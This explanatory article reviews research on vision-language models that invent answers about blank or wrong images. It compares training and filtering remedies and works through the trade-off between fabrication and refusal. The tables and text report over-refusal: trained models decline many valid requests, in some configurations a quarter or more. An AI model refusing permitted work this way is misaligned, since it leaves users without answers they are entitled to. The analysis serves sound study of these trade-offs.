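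The researchers trained ten models, three of them more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate fell in every configuration, from between 45.0 and 88.2 percent before training to between 2.9 and 18.1 percent afterwards. However, the lowest rate, 2.9 percent, came from a version of InternVL3-8B that declined to answer questions about 44 percent of the valid pictures, and its accuracy on valid pictures dropped from 53 to 36 percent.

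The random seed alone made a large difference to the cost, as four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show:

| | Mirage rate | False abstention | Correct on valid pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

Averaged over these runs, the mirage rate fell from 74 to 0.4 percent on black pictures, but only from 38 to 24 percent on wrong pictures of the same kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The training carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left one of ten subject areas out of the decline stage and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the full method trained on all ten.

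To find out which training examples matter, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the decline stage on its own with different sets:

| Training examples | Mirages, black | Mirages, wrong picture of the same kind | Mirages, wrong picture of another kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid and wrong of the same kind | 62% | 25% | 5% | 11% |
| Valid and both wrong kinds | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
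| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| All four, wrong pictures chosen at random | 0% | 16% | 1% | 24% |
| Valid pictures with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

The model had to be trained on black and wrong pictures paired with a refusal, but the wrong pictures didn't have to be chosen carefully. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures didn't help.

The evidence for the contrast stage is weak. On the same 500 questions, using both stages instead of the decline stage alone lowered the mirage rate only from 6.1 to 6.0 percent and raised false abstention from 22 to 29 percent. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, using both stages lowered the mirage rate from 7.3 to 5.2 percent. The contrast stage alone made mirages more common. The researchers' proof that a contrast rules out models that ignore the picture applies to a different loss from the one they used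 in this stage.

The main results don't show how a trained model responds to random noise, because every blank picture in the training and the main test was black. Training on wrong pictures alone reduced mirages on black pictures from 72 to 22 percent, so training could plausibly help somewhat with noise too. The trained model also declined to answer more often as valid pictures became more blurred, up to 75 percent of the time at the strongest blur, compared with 27 percent for the original model.

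TIDE is also unlikely to stop models from reporting faces in wood grain, because a photograph of wood is a valid picture that the model misreads. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models misread valid pictures, including visual illusions, accuracy was 56.2 percent before TIDE and 56.7 percent afterwards, a difference well within sampling error.

Training can also make a model too cautious on some questions and more prone to false reports on others. Hong and Quan twice tried to reduce made-up answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by training it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After the first attempt, it made up answers about nearly every black picture. In the second, the preferred responses were successful step-by-step reasoning and the rejected ones were the original made-up answers. Accuracy on complex questions rose by 24 points, but accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object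 was present fell from 85 to 46 percent because the model had become too reluctant to say yes. Yet when shown unrelated photographs, it asserted objects that weren't there 49 percent of the time, up from 15 percent.

### Checking an answer before showing it

A program can check, without using a model, that an image file arrived and that its pixels aren't all the same colour. This would catch failed uploads and blank pictures before anyone asks about them.

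A system can ask the model the same question about a black picture and distrust an answer that stays the same, although that answer may still be a correct guess. If the original picture is random noise, this comparison catches a made-up answer only if the model makes up a similar one for the black picture.

Hong and Quan used such comparisons to decide which questions a model should answer. They scored each question by how clearly the black picture registered and how much it changed the model's next-word probabilities. The model then answered only the best-scoring half. Across nine models, accuracy averaged 4.7 points higher on the answered half than on all questions, and 0.2 points lower on a random half.

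The gain varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 72.1 to 81.6 percent, but Pixtral-12B, which made up answers about most black pictures, fell from 66.9 to 66.2 percent. The method leaves half the questions unanswered and doesn't work with most closed models. The researchers measured the gain on valid photographs, so it doesn't measure how well the method would filter questions about noise.

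A system can also check whether the picture fits the question before the main model sees either. Ahmed and colleagues did this with SigLIP, which scores how well images and texts match, much as CLIP does. SigLIP scored a valid picture above a black one 99 percent of the time, but above a wrong picture of the same kind only 82 percent of the time. This check also works with closed models, because it uses only the picture and the question. However, it could let through a picture of a face-like object, which may match a question about a face quite well.

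On the 500 questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the remedies compared as follows:

| | Mirage rate | False abstention | Correct on valid pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45% | 2% | 55% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7% | 38% | 41% |
| Deciding first whether the picture fits | 1% | 71% | 24% |
| SigLIP check | 6% | 26% | 38% |
| TIDE, both stages | 6% | 29% | 45% |
| TIDE, decline stage only | 6% | 22% | 52% |

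The SigLIP check matched TIDE on mirages here, but it can only discard answers, while training can also improve the answers that remain.

A second model can instead filter the finished answers. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on document reading with 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images. Every model they tested reported content that the damage had removed, and did so more often for numbers than for text. Filtering with a language model reduced the false content that reached users by 36 percent on average and by up to 88 percent. But a filter can reduce false content simply by rejecting more answers, so the number of correct readings it removes matters just as much. Damaged documents are also easier to judge than ambiguous pictures, because the original shows what the text was.

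### Choosing how cautious to be

The best criterion depends on how common the target is and on what each kind of mistake costs. Adding the costs to the earlier formula for an observer's best criterion gives

k = d′/2 + ln{[(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)} / d′

Suppose a model with a d′ of 1.5 is given 1,000 scans, of which 100 contain a faint tumour. If a missed tumour and a false report are equally bad, the criterion k should be about 2.2. The model then finds 24 of the tumours and makes 12 false reports. If a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as a false report, k should be about 0.2, and the model finds 90 tumours but makes about 370 false reports. A hospital where a radiologist checks every flagged scan may accept that many, but it would be far too many for a program that tags people in a photo archive without anyone checking.

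The same calculation applies to refusals. If 10 of every 1,000 requests came with a black or wrong picture, in the same proportions as in TIDE's main test, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B would produce between 4 and 5 mirages and decline 26 valid requests. The version trained with seed 2 would produce less than one mirage but decline about 250 valid requests, while the seed 0 version would produce between 1 and 2 mirages and decline 35 valid requests. Some of these refusals would replace wrong answers, since the original model answered fewer than half of the valid questions correctly. Still, seed 0 looks like the better choice for an ordinary chat assistant.

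Developers can adjust the criterion that a random seed produces. Both of TIDE's refusals begin with the same token, and Ahmed and colleagues added a constant to that token's score at the start of the answer. For seed 2, this lowered false abstention on the 500 questions from 29 to 10 percent, while mirages rose from 6 to 10 percent and accuracy from 45 to 54 percent. When the researchers adjusted seed 0 to the same false abstention rate, its mirage rate was 12 percent, close to seed 2's 10 percent, so the two versions had differed mostly in how readily they declined.

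Requests for interpretation need different treatment. If someone asks what a cloud looks like or what an abstract painting suggests, "a horse" may be a good answer, and "the image does not show a horse" doesn't answer the question. TIDE's false abstention figures come from subjects such as radiology, documents and text in photographs, so they don't measure how often a trained model would refuse to interpret a cloud.

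No single criterion suits both questions about what an image resembles and questions about what it contains. Healthy people notice likenesses easily but seldom claim that the thing is really there. A model that applies the same strict criterion to both questions will report too few likenesses when a user asks about shapes in clouds, while a lenient criterion will lead it to count people who aren't there.
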